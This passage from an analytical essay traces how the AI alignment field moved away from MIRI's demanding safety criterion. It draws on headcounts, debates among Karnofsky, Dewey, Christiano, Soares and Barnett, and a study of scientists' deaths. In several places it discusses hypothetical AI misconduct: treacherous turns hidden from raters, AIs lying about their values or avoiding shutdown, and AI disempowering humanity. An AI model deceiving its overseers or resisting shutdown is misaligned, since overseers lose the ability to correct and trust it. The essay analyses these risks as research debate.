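A low e also doesn't prove that persuasion played no part. Someone who read MIRI's agenda as a student, read its critics and sided with them enters the field without the criterion, and the formula counts that person as an entrant, not a convert. The same is true of anyone who changes their mind after arriving but before the period ends, because the sum is correct only if e describes entrants' views at the end. If the period runs from 2015 to 2025, a researcher who arrived in 2021 with a demanding criterion and was persuaded to drop it in 2023 lowers e.

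### Headcounts by research area

The invented totals are close to real ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, with another 500 people in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The fitted growth rate for technical researchers is 21 percent a year, which doubles their number about every 3.6 years. At that rate, at least half of them at any time have been in the field for less than four years.

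The analysis lists organizations with a category and an estimated staff for each. Adding up the technical organizations still active in 2025 gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability (finding out how trained networks work inside) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of models' abilities and behavior | 100 | 17% |
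| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Agent foundations, other theory and provably safe AI | 13 | 2% |
| All other categories | 97 | 16% |
| Total | 604 | 100% |

Eight of the 13 posts in the theory row are in agent foundations, at three small organizations. MIRI's agent foundations team is listed with ten researchers and a closing date of 2024, and MIRI appears again in the non-technical list with five people in advocacy. By this count, the closure removed more than half of the field's agent foundations posts. Even if the team had stayed open, agent foundations would have had only 18 researchers out of 614, or about 3 percent.

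These figures are rough. The compiler based them on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and called them an intuitive guess. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30, and another estimated from past revisions that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. The figures for earlier years are less reliable, because the model gives each organization its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. It shows about 50 researchers in 2015, but one commenter remembered at most 30, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too many. The list also leaves out most people who work alone, probably including the researchers who left MIRI in 2024.

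*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda and draws on about 800 links. But its compilers specialized in almost none of the work it covers, and they spent about two hours on each entry.

Better counts would still not give a value for p, because they measure what people work on, and a researcher's topic is an unreliable guide to what they would accept as a solution. Someone may work on interpretability because they believe nobody should trust a superintelligence without understanding its reasoning. Someone else may study agency because the mathematics is interesting.

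### Selection for tractable problems

Why would so few newcomers end up in theory? In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, takes it as given that most of the field is "streetlighting", or working on problems because they are easy. He links to earlier arguments for this, tells researchers who disagree that they are not his audience, and asks how it came about.

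His main answer is selection. Two hypothetical graduates, Alice and Bob, each get support for a few months of research. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. Bob chooses debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Alice correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although neither he nor Alice has concluded that his problem is more important.

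Selection like this can work quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easier ones, and that each year half of those remaining in the first group give up, but only a tenth of those in the second. After three years, 12 or 13 people are left in the first group and 73 in the second. The share of the field working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 15 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

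Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation. His third character, Carol, realizes that sensor tampering could destroy the feedback researchers normally learn from. She sees no way to begin on that problem, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. This explanation is much weaker than the first. Wentworth says that anyone who is flinching will always find some rationalization, so nothing Carol could say would count as evidence that she had chosen well. Yet her justification might be correct, since he grants, when he describes selection, that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones.

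Neither explanation requires anyone to lose a post, and both would have applied in MIRI's best years. Posts matter to Alice in a narrower way, because her grant lasts a few months, while a salary for several years from an employer like MIRI would have let her keep going without results.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, gave the most substantial reply. He compared Wentworth to the older language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks only imitated understanding and so were no progress toward it, a view that became harder to defend as the networks improved. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but a minority of researchers still do good work. Wentworth accepted this but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI too, since many academics ignored the early papers on scaling up language models that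 now look most important.

They ended up agreeing about interpretability. Wentworth said that most of it was poor, but that it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected. In the 2025 headcount, a fifth of technical researchers work on interpretability. So even on Wentworth's view, a good part of the field's growth was in a subject that could eventually meet a demanding criterion, and the tiny number of posts in agent foundations makes the change look larger than it is.

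Other readers defended the drunk who looks for his keys under the light. One wrote that he at least has a chance of finding them if they happen to be there. Another argued that theorists had wasted as much effort by sticking to doomed approaches as experimenters had by choosing easy ones. This commenter noted that theorists' lists of the hard problems all differ, and that Paul Christiano alone had published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's, so most people who commit to one list are probably working on the wrong thing. Theorists did not all side with Wentworth either. Although he had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where people could make progress on the core problems, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize it, replied with a parody about a researcher called John who dismisses work he has not followed closely.

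When LessWrong users later reviewed the post, they still disagreed sharply. One gave it −4 points and thought that much of the so-called streetlighting was researchers rightly prioritizing tractable problems. Another gave it +4 and praised its account of recruitment, the part that the available figures contradict most directly.

### Who trains newcomers

Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of the problem. He believed that most newcomers came through university effective altruism clubs, which attracted fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thought people needed roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience before they could see how to approach the hard problems.

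A representative of MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, replied that only about 20 percent of participants in its last four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. The largest sources of applicants in the latest round were, in descending order, personal recommendations, posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and AI safety student groups. MATS is only one program, and some of the people who recommended it may have belonged to student groups, but these figures do not fit Wentworth's account.

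Introductory courses also seem to matter. One commenter on Wentworth's post complained that BlueDot, the organization behind AI Safety Fundamentals, had dropped its module on agent foundations. The commenter said that three-fifths of BlueDot's short course on why alignment is difficult consisted of articles about training models on human or AI feedback, and thought that BlueDot was preparing people for empirical jobs. The commenter had written an alternative course on agent foundations, but said that no alternative was widely known. If this description is accurate, a newcomer could finish the standard course without encountering the argument that good test results are not enough. But a course can drop a module on a method and still teach the criterion behind it, for example in a session on deceptive AI, so the missing module only suggests that the criterion was no longer taught.

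MIRI was partly responsible for this gap, because its turn to private research ended much of its public teaching while it still had the posts and the money. The AFFINE seminar had 30 fellows in 2026, when by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety fellowships of all kinds.

A training program can also influence people who arrive with other plans. A physics doctoral student who replied to Wentworth wanted to work on alignment but had no research idea of their own. Their only lead was MATS, and they worried it would teach them to do streetlight research. Some readers answered that a dull project would do no harm, because the student would hear arguments for many research directions and could choose again afterwards. Another thought it would use up the student's motivation and surround them with people who expected that kind of work, both during the program and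 later. The person from MATS defended its mentoring but agreed that new researchers should not have to write competitive grant applications so soon, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding.

### Who hires them and reviews their work

Someone who finishes training and wants to work on agent foundations has very few places to apply. The 2025 list has three: Dovetail Research with five researchers, CORAL with two, and Orthogonal with one. The same list has ten organizations for interpretability, and the largest, Anthropic, has an estimated 40 people working on it.

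Employers also influence what people learn before they apply. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed and could not find, so that programs like its own could prepare candidates better. This is sensible for a training program, since its participants need jobs, but it lets the organizations already hiring help decide what the next group of researchers will be able to do. A shortage of theory posts in one year can therefore reduce the number of trained theorists a few years later, even if nobody at the training program has a view about theory.

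Wentworth describes a further bias at AI companies. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two respected thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's views can be loosely read as allowing that racing might sometimes be good. Sam makes Paul's position official, but his company ends up with a version more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The names clearly point to real people, but Wentworth offers the story as a hypothetical and gives no evidence about any real decision. The incentive he describes is real enough, but it does not depend on MIRI's decline, because a company in a race would have had the same reason to prefer the easier standard if MIRI had been twice its size.

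Reviewers favor visible results too, particularly when grants are short. In the replies to Wentworth, one researcher thought almost all junior researchers keep producing papers for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped six months earlier, was much happier, and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. Another had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. A third pointed out that it is hard to decide who deserves the money if good work can look like nothing for years, a difficulty Open Philanthropy had already run into.

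One commenter claimed that people had been more candid about this five years earlier, saying more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to "eat and have friends", so they would work on something else. If so, those researchers still accepted the demanding criterion but had stopped trying to meet it. A student who joined them later would have seen only the work, and could easily have assumed that the standard it met was the one alignment required.

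A criterion could plausibly disappear because the people who held it lost their posts, without anyone refuting it, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mostly from people who replied to an angry post about the state of the field, many of whom already agreed with it. One commenter had met between 100 and 200 people who worked mainly on AI safety over about two years, and judged that the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. This is a larger sample than most commenters had, but it is still one person's impression, and it doesn't show what those people thought would be enough to solve alignment.

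### Whose judgment others borrow

Most people in alignment cannot assess every research program themselves, so they often rely on those who seem to know more. In one forum exchange, a participant cited MIRI's withdrawal as a reason to doubt less popular approaches to alignment in general. The participant argued that MIRI had experience, a good record and plenty of money, so if its leaders thought the research was not worth funding, that should count in any discussion of the alternatives.

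In reply, the other participant agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding would probably yield little, but remained hopeful about several other kinds of theory, most of which MIRI's leaders had not been following. The participant also asked for an argument instead of a reference to an organization, and thought people should trust MIRI less if they could not defend its position without citing it.

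A commenter on Wentworth's post, who had received support from MIRI in the past, thought many people had reasoned as the first participant did. MIRI "essentially declared defeat", in this commenter's words, and many took this to mean that every similar approach was doomed. People could also respond to MIRI's pessimism by telling themselves that if MIRI was right, nothing would help, so they might as well assume it was wrong. Someone who reasons like that drops the demanding criterion without finding any fault in it, because it seems to leave them nothing useful to do.

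Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on agent foundations as a method, but they kept their criterion for solving alignment. They knew the field better than almost anyone, so it is reasonable to treat their decision as evidence. Anyone who followed their judgment consistently would have kept the criterion too and become more pessimistic about meeting it.

MIRI's withdrawal could discourage others only because they still respected its opinion, which also suggests that the criterion didn't fade because MIRI had lost its standing. Another reader of Wentworth's post proposed funding researchers according to a forecast of how much MIRI would like their work in five years.

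Alignment researchers may be especially prone to adopting other people's judgments because nobody can yet check the most important claims. One commenter cited the economist Robin Hanson's distinction between people who try to back decisions that later prove correct and people who back whatever is popular. If the results arrive late or never, backing what is popular works better for getting money and influence. No one has yet had to align a system much smarter than people, so a researcher who is wrong about what that would take can have a long and successful career.

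### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) measured what happens to a research area after it loses a leading figure for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas. Their paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tests the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

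The economists studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. To define each scientist's subfields, they took the papers the scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life, and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic from their keywords, titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died, matched by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. If the number of papers in the first group, excluding the dead scientists' own, rose or fell after a death relative to the second group over the same years, the death was the likely cause.

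After a scientist died, papers by their former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and their papers drew mainly on research from outside it. They were also disproportionately likely to write important papers. The number of outsiders' papers in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase.

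Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the 452 scientists had used official power to keep others out. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure. After the deaths, outsiders' work increased by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more cited scientists and 4 percent in those of the less cited. The increase also tended to be smaller where a dead scientist's coauthors still sat on grant panels, although those comparisons were less certain.

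The study supports one part of the claim about alignment. A research area can change direction after it loses an important person, even though the loss doesn't refute that person's ideas. Newcomers account for most of the change.

The comparison is otherwise poor. A scientist's death is not evidence about the value of the research, while the closure of MIRI's team reflected its leaders' judgment of the work. FHI's closure is more like a death in this respect, but its researchers did not share a single criterion that could be lost. Soares and Yudkowsky are also still alive and arguing for their criterion. There is no sign that MIRI's prestige kept experimenters out of alignment research, and the number of technical researchers began to grow rapidly around 2020, when MIRI still had its team and its largest grants.

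Alignment research also grew differently, doubling between 2022 and 2025, while the life scientists' subfields stayed about the same size because newcomers roughly replaced the coauthors' lost output. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as those in which people work alone or in very small groups, and leave open whether the results hold for industrial research. Agent foundations resembles these small-group fields, and much empirical alignment work takes place in companies.

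In biology, a field may often benefit when its old leaders go, as the highly cited papers suggest, though the economists decline to draw conclusions for policy. In alignment, highly cited papers would be weak evidence of such a benefit, because citations reflect what later researchers find useful, and those researchers would be judging by the newer standard.

The study also measured papers and grants, not standards of proof. The newcomers mostly applied newer ideas to the subfield's existing questions, and their papers did not radically disrupt earlier work. Nothing in the results suggests that biologists began to accept weaker answers after a leading colleague died. Alignment researchers would have to have done so if MIRI's and FHI's losses had lowered the field's criteria.

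## Whether the demanding criteria lost the argument

Critics argued against MIRI's standard for solving alignment in public and at length. The exchanges go back to 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and were still going on in August 2026. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes work on such designs, which MIRI championed, as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches in AI safety. Some of the critics' arguments succeeded, but an argument can succeed against MIRI's work without refuting its criterion.

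| Outcome | What a critic has to show | What follows for the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion is unnecessary | People can make AI smarter than themselves safe without the explanation or guarantee it asks for | Researchers can drop it |
| The criterion is unreachable | Nobody can supply that explanation or guarantee, either ever or in the time left | It may still be what safety takes, and then building the system is dangerous |
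| The method failed | A particular research program will not meet the criterion | Researchers need another method |
| The premises changed | People are building AI in a way that the case for the criterion did not foresee | It needs a new argument, or applies to fewer systems |

Some researchers think the criterion is unnecessary, and others think nobody can meet it in time. Both groups may do the same work on language models, but they disagree about whether that work would make it safe to build a superintelligence.

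### Karnofsky's three objections

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, whose GiveWell Labs project later became Open Philanthropy, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute. He supposed that the institute had succeeded in producing a formal argument that its AI's goals were good, that it believed the argument was airtight, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The proof might be wrong, or its definition of safety might be incomplete. The programmers' intended values might be catastrophic in a way they had not anticipated. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that might not show until the AI had changed its surroundings a good deal. By the institute's own reasoning, any of these errors would probably be fatal. Karnofsky thought complex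 plans usually fail without feedback, and he described switching on such a machine as the world's largest bet on an untested theory.

Karnofsky argued that the criterion was unreachable. He wanted experiments in addition to a formal argument, so his own standard was no lower than MIRI's. MIRI conceded much of his argument in its 2013 article on the limits of proof.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then reports the action and the reasoning behind it, while an agent carries the action out. A tool does not have the goal of persuading its users, so they need not expect deliberate deception.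 He thought nearly all existing software worked this way or could easily do so, and that very intelligent software could too. Such a tool might even help people so much with the problem of giving AI friendly goals that all earlier theory on the subject would become useless.

If Karnofsky was right, the criterion was unnecessary, at least until somebody chose to build an agent. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that its writings had not clearly answered him. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one person, apparently Yudkowsky, argued that a mistake in a sufficiently advanced tool would look much like a mistake in an agent. The commenter did not deny that there might be some difference in safety, but thought that getting the underlying mathematics right was not much easier for a tool, even if "tool" sounded safer in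 English. Another commenter argued that people might still hand control to a tool by following its large and complicated plans without understanding them.

A systems administrator made the comment that has held up best. When he wanted something done, he first wrote a program that answered a question, and once it answered reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He saw this as the natural course of automation, and AI companies have followed it. Language models began by producing text for people to read, by 2021 OpenAI was developing one that could browse the internet, and companies now sell models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

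Karnofsky may have been right that tools are safer than agents, but that gives little protection if people build agents anyway. He foresaw this problem and wrote that anyone who unleashed an agent to win a race for power would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness. He concluded that security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents would do more good than theory. Twelve years later, MIRI also put stopping dangerous projects ahead of research, although it never accepted that the theory was unnecessary.

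Karnofsky's third objection was to the premises. He thought there was more than a 90 percent chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that programmers could only judge the intelligence of Apple's Siri by how helpful it was, so any successful system might already be friendly. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

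Later experience partly supports him. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of one with 175 billion, because the smaller one had learned from human feedback. In this case, the same training made the model more useful and made it behave more as people wished. But the raters saw only the model's answers, so their ratings could not rule out a treacherous turn, and the distinction between good goals and good behavior still matters.

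Part of the early debate did not address the criterion. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had defended it mainly by arguing that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He had rejected that reasoning in 2012, and noted then that MIRI's leading figures rejected it too.

### Dewey's 10 percent

Daniel Dewey, who had helped run Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, gave his own opinion a year later in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He first tried to state MIRI's case as well as he could. In his version, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Builders who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they need that account before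 they build it.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He wrote that unless people have some description of what an advanced AI is doing that makes them confident it will be aligned, "we should be very worried that it will cause a catastrophe." This is nearly the criterion Soares and Fallenstein set in 2014. But he doubted whether MIRI's theory would supply the description.

Dewey knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The best-known example of such a theory is AIXI, an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker recommendation than MIRI's. Engineers would have to approximate any such theory to use it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.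 The theory might also use the wrong concepts. For example, a neural network that learns to predict its inputs may, in principle, approximate Solomonoff's theory of learning, but knowing this might not help anyone see how the network could fail.

Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help if researchers did little other work on alignment. He halved this to 10 percent because other research might make the theory superfluous, mainly Christiano's idea of training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If people approve each step of the system's reasoning, a very harmful decision would have to result from a long series of approved steps. The system would also act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations.

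Such a system would not need to understand people perfectly. Christiano compared the range of good-enough behaviors to a large crater with the right behavior at its center. He argued that an AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will eventually bring it to the center. Yudkowsky had pictured human values as a small target that a designer would almost certainly miss. The two views differ greatly on how much precision alignment requires, and neither side could measure the target.

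Soares thought Dewey had summarized MIRI's case decently, but corrected the part about small mistakes. He did not think AI software had to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" before it was worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, and might also make it so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it. He worried about early decisions that look minor but make everything later much harder. His example was the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, not because its researchers had a particular accident in mind. If designers did not understand such problems,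 he expected them to rely on guesswork in many of their most important choices.

Other readers questioned whether Dewey's comparison was fair. One pointed out that Christiano's approach had received far less criticism than MIRI's, and might look more promising only because nobody had written down its problems yet. An AI limited to reasoning that people approve of would also have to compete with AIs without that limit. Christiano replied that his ideas were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticize, and that several of their difficulties would also appear in MIRI's approach. For example, Solomonoff's ideal learner had reliability problems much like those of ordinary machine learning. He suggested working on the shared problems first.

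Dewey's argument was a prediction that one method of becoming confident in an AI would fail. He proposed a different method, but still wanted enough of MIRI's research to continue that people would find out if he was wrong.

He also treated machine learning researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the theory, though he knew the inference was imperfect. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He rejected that explanation for machine learning researchers because they had readily adopted other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility and how to specify values. This is a reasonable argument about the theory's merits, but it doesn't count against the criterion, since corrigibility is itself part of a demanding criterion.

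### Learning from weaker systems

Christiano's later dispute with Yudkowsky was closer to being about the criterion. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) opens with a long list of agreements, including that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, perhaps without any clear warning that everyone would accept, and that current alignment efforts were inadequate. Someone who thought good test results settled the matter would not hold these views.

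Christiano accepted that researchers must get alignment right the first time they build a system that could take over. One of his main disagreements was that they could still learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. If weaker systems fail in similar ways, researchers can study those failures, fix them and see whether the fixes still work on the next generation. A full theory would then be unnecessary, or at least only one source of confidence among several.

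Soares gave the opposing view a month later in an essay on how various plans "miss the hard bits" of alignment. He reviewed other researchers' proposals, including Christiano's, and argued that most avoided the central difficulty, which is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than its good behavior does. He has often compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and in the ancestral environment their desires served that end fairly well. Once people became capable enough to invent contraception, their abilities still worked in the new conditions, but their desires no longer led as reliably to descendants. If AI follows this pattern, fixes that work for several generations of weak systems may fail on more capable ones.

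The two positions fit different kinds of failure. Developers will see when a model misunderstands instructions and can correct it, but a model headed for a treacherous turn will show no sign of it beforehand, or at most make some clumsy early attempts. Dewey admitted that some failures of this kind would not appear in earlier systems, but thought it more likely that at least some informative ones would. Soares put more weight on the failures that would not appear. So far neither has shown which kind is more common, and Christiano's argument makes the criterion look less necessary but doesn't prove that it is unnecessary.

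Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, made a related point in her 2025 review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. She argued that their claim that people get only one chance depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and that the book does too little to establish that such a leap will happen. If abilities rise gradually, people can learn from each generation before they build the next. In the book's defense, even if the last step is small, there will still be some first system that could take over, and nobody can have tested it in that position beforehand. However, a smaller step makes it more likely that the lessons of the previous system still apply, so the speed of progress affects how much confidence a test can give.

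Christiano has been more accurate than Yudkowsky about the speed of takeoff. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, judges in *What just happened?* (August 2026), his critical history of the field, that events have vindicated Christiano's forecast of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Events have also borne out Christiano's idea of "prosaic AGI," a very capable AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Both developments change the premises of the argument. They remove one reason to think that tests must fail, which is that weak AI will become overwhelmingly strong almost at once.

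Ngo thinks Christiano never found a defensible research strategy to go with his forecasts, so he does not conclude that Christiano won the whole dispute. The best-known candidate was iterated amplification, in which many copies of a system that safely imitates people work together on problems that no single person could solve. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the hard part in the interactions between the copies, and Ngo broadly agrees.

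### Understanding values and pursuing them

Language models gave critics a new argument because the models encode a great deal of information about what people want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether the success of GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic. He was addressing the older problem of writing human values down, and he stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AI would fail to understand those values.

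MIRI's early writings often stressed that human values are complex, so a programmer who tried to list them would leave out something vital. As Barnett put it, the programmer needed a function that gives the value of any outcome, which they could then connect to a machine that maximizes that value. An AI that understands values is not necessarily such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 answers moral questions about as sensibly as most people, so a developer could ask it how good an outcome is. If so, a problem that MIRI seemed to consider difficult had become much easier, almost as a side effect of training a model on text.

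MIRI answered that having the function does not make an AI care about it. Training corrects false beliefs about the world because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing comparable corrects goals that differ slightly from the developer's. A developer would still have to make human values part of the system's motives, not only its knowledge. MIRI had also always expected the hardest problems to arise at or above human level, which GPT-4 had not reached. Barnett agreed that instilling values might still be hard, but he was uncertain and thought there was little strong evidence either way.

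The two sides also meant different things by "human values." Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and nobody can check GPT-4's answers against that.

The function may also fail when a powerful search uses it. Suppose a model badly overrates one outcome in a million. A person who tests it on 1,000 ordinary outcomes has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. A machine that searches a billion outcomes for the highest rating will have about 1,000 of these errors to choose from, and if even one scores above the best real option, the machine will choose an error. This is a version of what early discussions called edge instantiation. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions therefore show that it can evaluate ordinary outcomes, but not that its evaluations would hold up under such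 a search. Christiano's crater suggests a way out, since an AI that only wants to be helpful might never search that hard, but this again depends on the AI's motives.

Barnett's argument changed the premises of the part of the 2014 agenda about specifying values. It is about as clear a success as any critic has had against MIRI's older writings. But the criterion concerned why a system would keep acting well, and his argument left that question open.

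### A theory of minds that nobody designed

MIRI's staff have said that their case never depended on a particular architecture. This seems right for the basic dangers, since an agent has the same reason to avoid shutdown whether someone wrote its goal in code or training happened to produce it. The claim is less convincing for MIRI's methods, because its 2014 agenda was largely a search for a reliable architecture. Modern developers train a network and then try to find out what they have made, rather than designing how it will reason.

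There are two arguments for studying idealized agents, and this change has weakened one more than the other. The first is that a precise mathematical theory would let people build an agent they understand. This argument has lost most of its force because companies are not waiting for such a theory. The second is that researchers who are less confused about agency could better predict, detect and fix faults in systems that others build. They would need clear concepts to do this, but perhaps not exact equations.

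Ngo makes a version of the second case. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building aligned AI from scratch. In his view, they overlooked the possibility that companies might build a very capable neural network without understanding it, and that researchers might then use a theory of intelligence to align it. He is now excited about agent foundations for this reason.

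Readers of *What just happened?* were divided. One, who had contributed important early results to agent foundations, saw little connection between that field and the alignment of AIs now being developed. They called it only "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any theory simple enough to write down would rest on absurd assumptions.

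Someone replying to this second reader asked whether people before Newton would have said the same about physics, or people before Darwin about life. A subject can look messy because nobody understands it yet, but examples chosen from the successes don't show how often messy subjects turn out to be simple, and the person replying conceded that some fields have not. Another reader observed that far fewer people had ever tried to find such a theory than had worked on improving deep learning.

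These arguments are all about the method. Someone could decide that no simple theory of intelligence exists and still hold that nobody should trust a superintelligence without an explanation of how it works. The explanation would have to come from somewhere else, such as detailed study of the trained network. If no explanation could be found there or elsewhere, the criterion could not be met.

### What the newest models are said to show

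By 2026, people could cite evidence from several years of increasingly capable language models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that as models become more capable, they also become better aligned by several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications. This is evidence against the simplest pessimistic forecast, that good behavior would visibly break down as capabilities grew.

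The same article, though one of the more optimistic readings of the evidence, does not claim that measured good behavior is enough. It warns that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one, but people give it ten times as much to do and each mistake costs twice as much, the expected damage rises tenfold. Models also remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately looks for inputs that make them misbehave.

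*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also combines good news with a warning. It reports growing optimism over the last half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, and explains why certain earlier concerns do not apply to these models. But it also offers a guess that the field has done only 10 to 20 percent of the work and is not on course to finish before superintelligence arrives. The warning is about time, since the paper suggests that alignment may be easier than the theorists feared, though it still expresses discomfort with leaving an AGI to align itself without supervision.

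Many people hope that AI will do the remaining work, as Karnofsky hoped in 2012 that tools would. This would let the field avoid the criterion if people could check what the AI produced. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes a passage in which Ngo lists building automated alignment researchers as a likely repeat of the field's past mistakes, because the work is so similar to making AI more capable. His objection concerns the plan's consequences and leaves open whether it would succeed.

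Improving test results are also weaker evidence here than elsewhere, because both sides expected them. Christiano and Soares would both predict that models follow instructions better as they learn to understand them. They disagree only about systems strong enough to get away with disobedience. An experiment could be more informative if it measured something they disagreed about beforehand, such as whether a method that finds hidden aims in one generation of models still finds them in a much more capable one.

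### Whether a long failure counts against the criterion

MIRI's theorists worked for about ten years and did not come close to a complete account of how an AI should reason. A simple calculation shows why this usually supports a different conclusion from the one many people draw, which is that the criteria should be less demanding.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the criterion is necessary for safety and, independently, a 50 percent chance that researchers could meet it at all. If they could, ten years of work would have a 40 percent chance of producing clear progress, and if they couldn't, it would have none. Ten years pass without clear progress. By Bayes' rule, the chance that researchers can meet the criterion becomes

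> (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The chance that it is necessary is still 60 percent, but the chance that it is both necessary and out of reach has risen from 30 percent to 37.5 percent. This person should therefore be more reluctant than before to build a superintelligence, which is roughly how MIRI's leaders reacted.

The result also depends on how serious the attempt was. Even if the criterion was within reach, so few people may have worked on the problem that they had only a 5 percent chance of clear progress. In that case, their failure lowers the probability that the criterion was within reach only from 50 percent to about 49. The reader who complained that hardly anyone had tried was in effect making this point.

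Failure to meet a criterion does bear on whether it is necessary if other people succeed without meeting it. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of heat, and they learned to make boilers safer partly from the ones that exploded. Having the theory first would have been useful but wasn't necessary. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also uses steam engines as a comparison, and estimates that making AI safe will take more effort than making steam engines safe did, though probably less than the Apollo program.

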